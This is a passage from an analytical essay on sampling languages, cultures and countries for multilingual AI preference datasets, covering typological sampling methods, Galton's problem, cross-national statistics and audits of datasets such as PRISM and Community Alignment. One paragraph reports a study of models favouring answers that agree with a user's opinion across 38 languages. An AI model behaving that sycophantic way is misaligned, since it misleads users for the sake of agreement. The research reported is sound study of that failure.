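A has the largest total distance, and B is furthest from A, so both methods start with A and B. MaxSum then picks C, whose distances to A and B add up to 3.87 + 2.24 = 6.11, compared with 2.83 + 2.83 = 5.66 for D. MaxMin picks D, because D is 2.83 from its nearest chosen language, while C is only 2.24 from B. MaxSum therefore selects two similar languages, B and C, because both are very unlike A.

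Ploeger and colleagues recommend MaxSum for variety samples and MaxMin for probability samples. MaxSum suits variety samples well because they should include extremes. MaxMin suits probability samples less well, because they need languages with separate histories and MaxMin guarantees only that the grammars differ. It could include two related languages whose grammars have diverged but which still share a script and much vocabulary. It could also reject an unrelated language whose grammar happens to resemble that of one already chosen, even though the rejected language would have been independent evidence.

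Each method returns the same list every time it is run on the same data and frame, and both can include creoles, which sampling by family skips. MaxSum favours languages such as Tariana, spoken in a remote part of the Brazilian Amazon, unless the frame is first limited to languages with annotators.

### How diverse the samples are

The researchers compared samples of 20 languages on four measures. Mean distance is the average over all pairs, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Overlap is the average share of questions on which two languages agree. Inclusion is the share of possible answers that occur at least once in the sample. Entropy measures how evenly the languages divide between yes and no, with 1 for an even split. For five languages, a four-to-one split on a question has an entropy of 0.72, and a three-to-two split has 0.97.

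| Method | Mean distance | Overlap | Inclusion | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Random by family | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Random by genus | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| MaxMin | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| MaxSum | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

MaxSum and MaxMin perform best on every measure. This was almost guaranteed for mean distance, which the authors call a sanity check, and the other measures use the same Grambank answers. Sampling by family or genus gives very little more grammatical diversity than choosing languages at random.

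A random draw should roughly mirror the languages in the database, so the database's entropy is probably near 0.7. The distance methods produce samples with entropies of 0.82 and 0.86, which are more evenly mixed than the database. The more even mix is useful for finding where a model fails, but it's a drawback in a sample meant to estimate an average.

### What improves the estimate

The researchers next tested whether diverse samples predict a model's average performance. Besides multilingual BERT, they ran three other models on the Bible-verse task from the Taxi1500 dataset, which has six possible topics. The table gives accuracy in per cent for samples of 20 languages. Results for the three random methods are averages over ten draws.

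| Model | Convenience | Random | By family | By genus | MaxSum | MaxMin | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 39.7 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| XLM-R Base | 56.8 | 13.0 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 11.0 |
| XLM-R Large | 59.7 | 12.4 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 5.9 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Glot500-m | 54.6 | 16.8 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 9.6 | 13.9 | 14.4 |

For XLM-R Large, the convenience sample overestimates accuracy by almost 50 points, and a plain random sample reduces that error by 47 points. As with multilingual BERT, nearly all the improvement comes from no longer choosing languages for convenience.

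Sampling by genus appears most accurate when averaged over ten draws, with an error of 0.2 points or less for three of the four models. However, averaging partly cancels out the errors of individual draws, and a developer would draw only once. Based on the reported spread between draws, a single sample by genus would typically miss by about 1.3 to 3.5 points, depending on the model. MaxMin's estimates were 0 to 3.5 points too low, and MaxSum's were 1.0 to 4.8 points too low. Measuring grammatical distance therefore brought no clear gain in accuracy over drawing at random from genera.

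A bigger weakness is that the test mainly measures how many languages in a sample the model had learned to read at all. Guessing at random among six topics would be right about 17% of the time, and all four models did worse than that on average across all languages, so they must have failed completely in most of them. However, the convenience sample still gave too high an estimate when the test was repeated using only languages from each model's pre-training data.

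Their translation experiment is more informative, because the model could do the task. It translated into English from 89 languages written in the Latin script, with an average BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, of 32.7. The convenience sample gave 46.6, MaxMin 31.5 and MaxSum 30.1. Ten draws by genus averaged 33.0, and a single one would typically have missed by about one point, much like MaxMin. A single plain random draw would have missed by nearly four. Here, sorting languages by descent clearly helped, and using grammar instead did no better. (With so few languages in the frame, the same small families probably turned up in most draws, which would have steadied the results.)

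In a third experiment, on how finely models split words in 571 languages, the researchers compared their methods only with convenience sampling. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of selecting languages by distance from the benefit of dropping the convenient ones.

A developer who wants a fair average can sample languages at random from genera with no visible loss. MaxSum is better for a pessimistic estimate if unusual grammar is what makes a model fail.

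### Whether grammar matters for preferences and safety

Grammar seems to affect how well skills carry over between languages. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026) used grammatical and other typological features to predict how much training in one language helps another. Its predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.73 for pairs of languages in different scripts and 0.60 for pairs in the same script. A model using only the scripts had a correlation of 0.14. But *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) found that the best measure of similarity varies with the task.

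The link is weaker for reward models. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) tested whether a reward model trained in one language could be used to align a language model in another. In summarisation, English benefited most from Vietnamese, and shared grammatical features did not strongly predict success across the six languages. *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) studied reward models that score each step of a model's reasoning. The one trained on Russian did best in French, Swahili, Chinese, Telugu and Thai. Of these, only French is related to Russian, though the paper describes all five as unrelated. This result is a poor guide to preferences, because the correctness of a reasoning step depends little on taste or custom.

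*M-RewardBench* (2024) found that, among its 23 languages, reward models scored highest in those from the Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan families. It attributes this to these families including languages with plenty of training data, such as English and Chinese.

The best evidence that grammar affects transfer between languages comes from moral reasoning. *MET* (2026) trained a small Qwen model in each of six languages and tested each model in all six. Training in Korean improved results in Hindi by 2.1 points, and training in Hindi also improved results in Korean. Both languages put the verb last, and the paper concludes that linguistic similarity drives transfer while cultural similarity does not. Chinese does not fit this pattern, because it has the same word order as English, Spanish and Malay but did not share their gains. The paper attributes this to the Chinese script, but with only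 six languages, it is easy to find some feature that fits each result afterwards.

Most safety researchers have not measured grammar. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) set out to test whether safety declines with linguistic distance, but it compared its own results for languages of India with another paper's results for European languages, and left a controlled comparison to future work.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily six models favoured answers that agreed with a user's opinion in 38 languages. A language's resource level (how much data it has) explained 32% to 72% of the variation between languages, depending on the model. Adding language family and script raised this to between 61% and about 90%. The authors took the increase as confirmation that a language's structure matters.

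The increase is much less impressive than it looks. Each of 13 of the 38 languages is the only one in its script, so a separate term for each script would fit those languages perfectly whatever their scores. With a term for every family and script, meaningless labels would explain on average about two-thirds of the variation that resource level left unexplained. The real labels explained between 42% and 67% of it.

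Distance from English does not reliably predict safety either. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations with harmful requests in ten languages, and 22 of the configurations failed most often in English.

The case for selecting preference data by grammar is weak. Grammar probably affects how well a model understands a prompt and writes its candidate responses, but there is little reason to expect people to want different advice because their language puts verbs at the end of a clause.

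### Other distances

MaxSum and MaxMin work with any table of distances between pairs of languages. Ploeger and colleagues showed this by using MaxMin with map coordinates to pick 20 languages spread around the globe.

Replacing grammar would also avoid the problem of missing data. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that Grambank has no entries for German, Spanish, Bulgarian or Romanian. A developer can hardly plan preference data without German and Spanish. URIEL, the database behind lang2vec, draws on several sources, but its revision, *URIEL+* (2024), reports that default values for missing data made some of URIEL's distances unreliable.

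Another remedy is to fill the gaps with data from similar languages. *emb-diversity* (2026) did this and then computed the Vendi score, which can be read as the number of completely distinct languages in a set. Dutch, Danish, Swedish and German scored 1.3, while Dutch, Hungarian, Basque and Yoruba scored 2.4. Filling gaps this way probably makes similar languages look more alike than they are.

Script is easy to record, but two languages either share a script or don't, which leaves the algorithms with many ties. The average number of pieces a model's tokenizer splits a word into is a finer measure and needs no grammar database. Shah and colleagues found more sycophancy in languages with more pieces per word, at least in general-purpose models. This measure would have to be recalculated for every model, which is awkward for a dataset that many models will use.

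Resource level only ranks languages from most to least resourced. MaxSum would select languages mostly from the two ends of that ranking, so a fixed quota for each level makes more sense.

A developer could also measure preferences directly in a small pilot. Annotators in a dozen languages would judge the same prompts, and the rate of disagreement between two languages would serve as their distance. This brings back the circularity, because languages chosen for their disagreement in the pilot will exaggerate how much preferences vary. That may not matter for training data, where the developer wants to cover the disagreements rather than estimate how common they are. A safer use of the pilot is to check which ready-made distance best predicts disagreement, and then select languages by that distance. Researchers on child language have similarly chosen languages by a dozen grammatical traits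 known to affect how children learn to speak, but nobody seems to have a comparable list for preferences.

Differences in values are the most obvious candidate for such a list, but they are differences between groups of people, not between languages. A table with one row for Spanish would have to treat Spain, Mexico and Bolivia as if their people held the same values.

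## Sampling cultures and countries

English, like Spanish, would need several rows. People speak English in Nigeria, India and the United States, but a developer who collects English comparisons in one of these countries can't assume that people in the other two would judge advice about marriage or religion the same way.

Countries don't match languages either. *Language and Region Codes for the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample* (Burton, 1999) lists the language families of 186 societies that anthropologists often compare. Among them, the Tiv, Igbo and Hausa live mainly in Nigeria and speak languages from two families. The Gond, Santal, Garo and villagers of Uttar Pradesh live in India and speak languages from four.

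A shared language can be misleading evidence about a people's past. The Mbuti of central Africa speak a Bantu language, but Burton warns that this does not mean they share a long history with other Bantu speakers. Developers therefore have to choose cultures as well as languages, and anthropologists have more experience than linguists in choosing cultures.

### Galton's problem

In 1889 the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage and descent customs in 350 cultures. He found that some customs occurred together far more often than chance would explain, and took this as evidence that societies evolve through the same stages (Eff 2001, *Does Mr. Galton Still Have a Problem?*). The statistician Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have got their customs from a common source, "so that they were duplicate copies of the same original".

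Societies can share a custom because they descend from one earlier society or because one borrowed it from another, so 350 societies provide fewer than 350 independent cases. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. It includes both the genealogical bias (from shared descent) and the areal bias (from borrowing) that typologists worry about.

*Neighbours and relatives* (Bromham and Yaxley, 2023) gives the example that countries with more IKEA stores have won more Nobel prizes, because both are concentrated in northern Europe. Counting each Scandinavian country separately makes one regional history look like several independent confirmations of a link. Random sampling would not solve this problem, because a random sample from a list of related societies would still include related ones.

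Another member of Tylor's audience, H. W. Flower, objected that the method depended on comparing units "of equivalent value", according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*. A village and a large state are not equivalent, and neither are Tuvalu and India.

### One community at one date

Anthropology's best-known answer to Galton's problem is a fixed list of societies, which Murdock and White (1969) published in *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*. They began with more than 1,250 societies and grouped neighbours with very similar cultures into clusters. They then used Murdock's grouping of these clusters into 200 "sampling provinces", where the similarities were weaker but still suggested a shared history.

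Murdock and White planned to take one society from each province. They dropped two provinces because they could not tie the evidence to a place and date, split two others in half, and left out 14 that were too similar to another province. That gave 186 societies, with 28 to 34 in each of six world regions.

Each society in the sample is represented by a single community at a single date. The Russians, for example, are the people of one locality in 1955, and the Romans are those of the year 110. Murdock and White insisted on this because earlier researchers had combined customs that may never have existed together, since they came from different centuries or districts.

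Murdock and White usually chose the earliest date with a good description for each society, since contact with Europeans had made the world's cultures more alike. For the same reason, they excluded the Belgians, Dutch, English, French, Germans, Italians, Portuguese and Spaniards. Within a province they mostly took the society with the best ethnography, so bibliographic bias remained. Native English speakers were the main authorities on 62% of the societies, even though Murdock and White had deliberately looked beyond English sources.

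Murdock and White's sample does not work as a list of places to hire annotators. Only 9% of its data describe the period after 1950, according to the 2025 release in the D-PLACE database, and it leaves out the English and the Spaniards.

Two of its rules would transfer well to preference data, though. One is to record exactly where and when each judgement comes from, because comparisons labelled only "Arabic" could come from Morocco or Iraq. The other allows a researcher who can't use the chosen society to substitute another from the same province, such as the Yoruba for the Fon. Similarly, a developer who can't find annotators in one country could recruit from a list of similar countries drawn up in advance, instead of adding more people from wherever recruitment is easiest.

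### How independent the 186 societies are

Murdock and White tested their own sample by arranging the societies in a line, with each next to those it most resembled in location and culture. They then scored how much pairs differed in language, economy, political organisation and rules of descent. They scored each trait from 0 (alike) to 2 (very different). The total would average 5.80 for random pairs, but it averaged 4.18 for adjacent societies.

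Pairs of societies differed as much as random pairs only when they were about nine places apart. Murdock and White concluded that a sample free of shared history could contain only about 20 societies, which they considered too few for reliable correlations.

Eff later tested 1,700 variables recorded for the sample. About 44% were more similar among nearby societies, and 43% were more similar among societies with related languages. Chance alone would have produced about 10% on each test.

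The clustering varied by topic. All the variables on adolescent initiation ceremonies clustered by distance, and 97% clustered by language. For parental acceptance and control of children, the figures were 12% and 10%, about what chance would give.

Eff's language measure also gave partial credit to languages from the same "language continent", so some of the 43% may reflect geography. Burton's team used a more detailed language family tree to study how societies divide work between men and women. They found that societies with related languages divided work similarly only among Bantu speakers, and the effect was too weak to change their conclusions. Burton inferred that such effects probably arise only among very closely related languages. If preferences follow the same pattern, sampling by genus would remove most of the duplication.

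Preferences about chatbot answers might also cluster on some topics but not others. Neighbouring societies could agree about coming-of-age customs but disagree about how strict parents should be. A developer could check this by measuring agreement separately for each topic.

Spacing out the societies in the sample also can't make them all equally unrelated. Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018), in *Parasites and politics*, point out that the sample's Maori and Marquesan societies should resemble each other more than either resembles the Balinese.

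The other main criticism concerns variation within a society. Murdock and Morrow (1970), in *Subsistence Economy and Supportive Practices*, warned that data from one local group might not hold for the Chinese or the Russians as a whole. Slingerland, Atkinson and colleagues (2020), in *Coding culture*, accept that grouping people into any unit larger than the individual loses some variation, and say the acceptable loss depends on the question.

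### Countries as data points

Surveys and annotation companies usually work by country, and Galton's problem applies to countries too. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) gives the example of Tonga and Tuvalu, which are separated by 1,500 kilometres of ocean but share customs inherited from a common Polynesian population.

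To measure such ties, they calculated how closely the languages of any two countries are related:

$$w_{lm} = \sum_j \sum_k p_{lj}\,p_{mk}\,s_{jk}.$$

Here $p_{lj}$ is the share of country $l$'s people who speak language $j$, $p_{mk}$ is the share of country $m$'s people who speak language $k$, and $s_{jk}$ ranges from 0 for languages in different families to 1 for the same language. Suppose 60% of one country speaks language A and 40% speaks an unrelated language B, while everyone in a second country speaks A. The two countries' closeness is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$.

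This handles multilingual countries better than assigning each country one language. But when few people in a former colony speak the coloniser's language, it gives little weight to the laws and schools the colony inherited from the coloniser.

Linguistic closeness accounted for roughly half of the variation between countries in how traditional their values are, and roughly 80% of the variation in how much their people emphasise self-expression over survival. This is the best evidence so far for the assumption that preferences follow language ancestry, although it concerns national averages of survey answers. A country's wealth also followed language ancestry, so it could explain part of the pattern.

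Most researchers ignore these ties. Claessens and colleagues reviewed 100 highly cited papers, half on economic development and half on cultural values. They found that 42% of the development papers, but only 8% of the values papers, included at least one analysis that accounted for relatedness or proximity. They saw no sign of improvement over time, and papers in more prestigious journals did no better.

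They then simulated data for 236 nations in which two traits had no effect on each other, and counted how often a standard analysis wrongly reported a link. The rate should be 5%. The table shows the results when ties between nations explained 80% of the variation in both traits.

| Method | Neighbours resemble each other | Linguistic relatives resemble each other |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 77% | 36% |
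| Control for language family | over 50% | 32% |
| Control for continent | 35% | little improvement |
| Control for the average of nations within 2,000 km | 6% | little improvement |
| Model using distances between nations | 23% | still too high |
| Model using linguistic closeness | still too high | false links eliminated |

Controlling for continent or language family works badly because some countries within each group are more closely tied than others. The 2,000-kilometre control removes almost all the false links between neighbours, but it also makes real links harder to detect.

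Claessens and colleagues repeated 12 published analyses that had each found a link between two national traits. When they controlled for distance or linguistic ancestry, six of the links were no longer distinguishable from zero. Four of these were about economic development and two about values. The analyses they repeated were mostly the simplest in the original papers, and they say they have not refuted the papers' claims.

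### Whether to control by default

The psychologist Plamen Akaliyski objected to applying such controls by default, arguing that in some circumstances they distort the result. Claessens and colleagues replied that his commentary misread their argument in places and overstated the danger.

A further response, *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, defends the simulations. It correctly argues that the usual controls fail whether or not anyone has a better method. It also says that each of the better models worked best when its assumptions matched how the simulated data arose. That is a limitation, since nobody knows how much of the similarity between actual countries comes from descent, borrowing or something else, such as a shared colonial past.

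*Non-Independence of Nations* (2025), published in *Cross-Cultural Research*, separates three issues: confounding in general, where a third factor affects both traits; Galton's problem, a special case of confounding; and relatedness that is only a statistical nuisance. Its simulations show that a default control can remove bias, improve precision, have no effect, reduce precision or introduce bias.

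Suppose a researcher wants to know whether religiosity reduces support for divorce. If ancestry affects both, controlling for it removes a bias. If ancestry affects only support for divorce, the control makes the estimate more precise. But if ancestry affects only religiosity, the control makes the estimate less precise, because it removes much of the variation in religiosity. A control can also introduce bias if it is a result of the traits under study, for example if religion and family customs had both influenced which languages people speak today.

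*Non-Independence of Nations* has the better argument about what to do by default, but Claessens and colleagues are right that ignoring Galton's problem is common and risky. For preference data, whether the problem arises depends on the claim. It affects a developer who claims that people in poorer countries prefer more deferential answers, because that claim treats each country as a separate piece of evidence, but not one who only wants to know which answers Peruvians prefer. Under either side's view, sampling from unrelated and distant countries would help test the claim about poorer countries, though it wouldn't rule out every other explanation.

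### Two dimensions of values

A developer who wants countries with different values, not just different locations, could use the World Values Survey. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel describe their two-dimensional map of countries in *Exploring the Unknown* (2005).

The first dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional societies stress religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, and they reject divorce, abortion and euthanasia. Secular-rational societies put less weight on those values and are more accepting of all three practices.

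The second runs from survival to self-expression values. Where survival values dominate, people put economic and physical security first. They trust others less and are less tolerant of foreigners and gay people than people in places where self-expression values dominate, who care more about quality of life.

The dimensions come from factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying scales that account for many differences. The two dimensions accounted for more than half of the variation between countries in answers to more than twenty questions about values, and they emerged again when the survey added 23 countries.

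The World Values Survey's announcement of its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) goes further and states that human belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions. This is too strong, because the dimensions leave a large part of the variation between countries unexplained, and the map omits all the variation within countries. The scales also weren't designed to measure what people want from a chatbot. Two countries could be close together on the map even if their people disagree about whether an answer should be blunt or tactful.

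Inglehart and Welzel also measured what share of the variation between countries' positions is predicted by a country's economy and its cultural zone, such as Protestant Europe or the Islamic countries.

| Predictor | Traditional to secular-rational | Survival to self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Economy alone | 33% | 76% |
| Cultural zone alone | 56% | 53% |
| Both together | 76% | 79% |

On the second dimension, cultural zone adds only 3 points once the economy is in the model, so much of the 80% that Claessens and colleagues attributed to linguistic ancestry for the same values could be due to wealth. On the first dimension, zone adds 43 points, so heritage matters beyond wealth. A developer should therefore choose countries that differ in both zone and income. Five rich countries from five zones would vary much less on the second dimension than on the first.

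The survey also sampled countries by convenience. Its early rounds contained too many rich countries, because researchers found it harder to recruit colleagues and raise money in poor ones. Turkey, Albania and Azerbaijan, where governments had tried to limit the influence of Islam, made up most of the mainly Islamic countries. To compensate, Inglehart and Welzel split the Nigerian and Indian samples into Muslims and non-Muslims, and treated each group of Muslims as a separate country.

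Researchers also disagree about whether the survey's value scores are comparable across countries. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues defend testing whether questions measure the same thing in each country (*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*). Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues think the problem of questions measuring different things is overstated (*Non-invariance?*, 2021). Welzel and Inglehart had earlier argued that answers that don't correlate at the individual level can still form a meaningful scale for countries (*Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, 2015). If so, the scale may be fine for choosing countries but would poorly predict which answer an individual annotator will pick.

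### Variation inside a country

In *On "Nationology"*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues defend treating countries as units of culture. They argue that culture is collective by definition, and that averaging over many people cancels out individual quirks and reveals a country's central tendency. Claessens and colleagues also accept that people are culturally more similar within countries than across them.

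Both points can hold even if most disagreement is between people in the same country. Let $\rho$ be the share of all variation in some preference that lies between countries, and let $n$ be the number of people sampled at random in each. The share of the variation in the measured country averages that reflects real differences is

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $\rho$ is 10%. With 1,000 people per country, 99% of the variation in the country averages reflects real differences between countries. With 10 people per country, only 53% does, so a small group of annotators can make countries look different when they are not. However many people take part, 90% of the variation in individual preferences is still between people in the same country, so even almost perfectly accurate country averages could be a poor guide to what a particular user wants.

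This matters especially for training, because a reward model learns from individual choices. If it learns only the majority preference in each country, it will serve minorities badly everywhere, no matter how many countries the sample includes.

### Using countries as strata

Countries are still useful strata. People in a country share laws, schools and much of their news, and population figures are easy to find. Dividing a sample by country also guarantees that each chosen country is included, whatever the value of $\rho$.

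Neighbouring countries may add little, however. Claessens and colleagues reanalysed older data on traditional values and estimated, from the geographical part of their model, a correlation of 0.96 between countries 1,000 kilometres apart. For economic growth, the estimate was only 0.42. These estimates are uncertain, but a developer who can sample only ten countries should probably not include two close neighbours with similar incomes and religious histories.

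Flower's objection also applies to sampling by country. Giving India and Tuvalu one stratum each treats them as equivalent, although India has far more people and contains several language families and religions. Large, diverse countries need several strata, divided by region, religion or language. The most important of these divisions probably varies by country, and a pilot could help identify it.

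The best unit to sample for preference data is probably a combination of language and country, such as English in Nigeria or Tamil in India. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people in five countries, but sampling only one language per country cannot separate the effects of language and country. If Hindi speakers in India and Spanish speakers in Mexico prefer different answers, the cause could be the language or the country.

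A developer could better separate the effects of language and country by collecting English and Hindi comparisons in India, and English and Hausa comparisons in Nigeria, all on the same prompts. Differences between the two English groups would suggest an effect of country, while differences between the two Indian groups would suggest an effect of language or of the people who use it. Indians who choose to work in English tend to be more educated and urban than those who work in Hindi, so the developer would need to recruit people of similar backgrounds, or ask bilingual annotators to judge some prompts in each language.

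## What multilingual preference datasets represent

The mix of languages and countries in existing preference datasets depends more on how builders recruited participants than on any sampling plan. Some builders paid annotators in chosen countries, while others opened a website and collected votes from whoever visited. Several builders call their datasets representative, but they mean different things by the word.

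### Datasets with paid annotators

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to widen the range of people who give feedback on chatbots. They recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose themselves. They scored up to four answers in each turn, and the dataset has 27,172 turns.

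Kirk and colleagues call only the UK and US samples in PRISM representative, because Prolific could match participants to the census by age, ethnicity and gender only in those two countries. Even in these samples, they found some skew. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas that gave each region similar numbers of participants. All the participants spoke English, and about 99% of the comparisons are in English. Kirk and colleagues say that the sample as a whole "still skews White, Western and educated".

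Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues built at Meta, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each comparison, an annotator chose the best of four answers. The annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi make up 66% of the data. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers. Zhang and colleagues call the dataset "the largest and most representative multilingual and multi-turn preference dataset to date".

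NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, recruited through two vendors. About 80% of the comparisons are in English. The other 8,063 are in Chinese (30.2% of them), Korean (10.4%), French and Spanish (10.1% each), Japanese (7.0%), German (6.2%), Russian (6.0%), Portuguese (5.6%), Italian (5.2%), Vietnamese and Dutch (2.4% each), Polish (2.2%) and Indonesian (2.1%). Wang and colleagues call these proportions representative of ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered by April 2023.

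In conference slides, Wang and colleagues go further and say that annotators from many regions "reflect Global Preferences", but the annotators' locations do not support this. For the general English prompts, 85% of the annotators lived in the US, Britain or Canada. The annotators for the non-English prompts lived in more varied places, but only 3.8% were in Africa and 0.2% in India.

Cleaning narrowed the data further. Three to five people judged each comparison. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed most, and discarded the comparison if even those were far apart, because they took such disagreement to mean that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. This rule removes careless work, but it also removes prompts on which careful people strongly disagree. If Spaniards and Argentines wanted different answers to a question about family,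 that question could disappear from the Spanish-language data.

Indonesian has more than 200 million speakers, but its 2.1% share is only about 170 comparisons. Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *INDOPREF*, collected 4,099 Indonesian comparisons from 522 prompts that native speakers wrote themselves or adapted from Indonesian sources. They acknowledge that their annotators were few and came from a narrow range of backgrounds, so the dataset represents the language better than its speakers.

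### Datasets from volunteers and visitors

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes its dataset as the product of a worldwide crowd-sourcing effort. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. This is the volunteer dataset mentioned earlier, in which English, German and Spanish make up 80% of the data. Zhang and colleagues describe it as mostly English and Spanish.

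LMArena (2025), a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer, released 140,000 conversations with votes from April to July 2025. It reported more than 100 languages, with English slightly over half. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) reports 126 languages, with English at 52%, Polish at 10%, Russian at 7% and Chinese at 5%. Polish has about 40 million speakers and Chinese well over a billion, so these shares reflect who uses the website rather than how many people speak each language. There are also fewer voters than votes, since about 30% of the votes followed an earlier vote in the same session, and one session had 118 votes.

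The French government runs a similar website. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that it collected more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026. French accounts for 89.1% of the prompts and English for 8.6%. Visitors need no account and are not paid, so the team knows little about who they are. Schools and universities use the site widely, which probably explains why it has received more prompts in Latin than in Portuguese. Termignon and colleagues describe the visitors only as "a predominantly French-speaking general audience", and warn that self-selection affects their ranking of models.

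### Families, genera and macroareas

The table below uses the genera of the World Atlas of Language Structures and macroareas based on landmasses. The last three columns count only languages with a known share of at least 0.1%. They therefore include only the three largest languages in OpenAssistant and the four largest in LMArena, so the full counts for these datasets are higher.

| Dataset | Size | People | Languages | Families | Genera | Macroareas |
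|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 27,172 scored turns | 1,500 paid participants | English 99% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 choices among four answers | 3,603 paid annotators | English 34%; French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi 66% | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 comparisons | over 6,400 paid annotators | English 80%, Chinese 6%, twelve others 14% | 6 | 8 | 2 |
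| OpenAssistant | 461,292 ratings | over 13,500 volunteers | English, German and Spanish 80%; 32 others 20% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| LMArena release | 140,000 votes | website visitors | English 52%, Polish 10%, Russian 7%, Chinese 5%, 122 others 26% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| compar:IA | over 250,000 votes | website visitors | French 89%, English 9%, others 2% | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Every language counted here except Indonesian originated in Eurasia. Macroareas classify languages by origin, so Community Alignment's Portuguese counts as Eurasian even though the data comes from Brazilians. If preferences depend more on where people live than on where their language originated, the dataset is more varied than its single macroarea suggests.

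### The effective number of languages

A count of languages treats one with 70,000 votes and one with a single vote as equals. The effective number of groups corrects for this. If $p_i$ is the share of the data in language $i$, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

If four languages each have a quarter of the data, the effective number of languages is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the number falls to 1.06.

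For the LMArena release, the squares of the four known language shares sum to $0.52^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.07^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.288$, and one divided by 0.288 is about 3.5. The other 122 languages hardly change this. The result is still 3.5 if they divide the remaining 26% evenly, and 3.3 if the 26% is as concentrated as it can be with no language above Chinese's 5%. The data are therefore as concentrated as if they came from three or four equally common languages, and two votes drawn at random have about a 29% chance of being in the same language.

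The formula counts Polish and Russian as no more alike than Polish and Chinese, so it is worth applying to language families as well. English, Polish and Russian are all Indo-European and together have 69% of the votes. Even if each of the other 122 languages belonged to its own family, the effective number of families would be only 2.1.

| Dataset | Languages | Effective number of languages | Effective number of families |
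|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | almost all English | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Community Alignment | 5 | at most 4.5 | 1.0 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all | 14 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, non-English part | 13 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| OpenAssistant | 35 | at most 4.7 | at most 1.6 |
| LMArena release | 126 | 3.3 to 3.5 | at most 2.1 |
| compar:IA | 10 largest | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The non-English part of HelpSteer3-Preference is by far the best balanced, although nearly half of it is in Indo-European languages. It has only 8,063 comparisons, far fewer than Community Alignment.

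A low effective number matters most to a developer who trains one reward model on all the data, because the largest languages will dominate its training. Someone who wants only the Polish votes is much less affected, since LMArena has about 14,000 of them, more than the entire non-English part of HelpSteer3-Preference.

Most of the 126 languages have far fewer. Anugraha and colleagues combined the LMArena votes with other data to train a reward model on 72 languages, which they call the broadest coverage to date. They kept only examples that a smaller model could not solve consistently and a stronger one solved in every set-up they tried. That left 441,199 examples, from which they selected 100,000 for training. In this final set, 21 low-resource languages supplied a total of 33 examples.

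### How representative Community Alignment is

Community Alignment's five languages come from three genera (Germanic, Romance and Indic), but all are Indo-European, so the dataset covers only one language family. If annotators in all five countries shared a preference, the data could not show whether speakers of unrelated languages share it. Including comparisons in Tamil, a Dravidian language spoken in India, would have added a second family without adding a country.

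The dataset does much better on other measures. Four of its languages have hundreds of millions of speakers each, and its annotators live on four continents. Zhang and colleagues also built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries, with 2,215 annotators in total. PRISM has comparable subsets for just two countries.

In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues explain that they avoid calling these subsets "representative", although Kirk and colleagues used the word for much the same kind of matching. Zhang and colleagues reserve it for a separate survey that also matched people on education and region. They are less careful in the abstract, where they apply the word to the whole dataset, including the annotators they left out of the balanced subsets.

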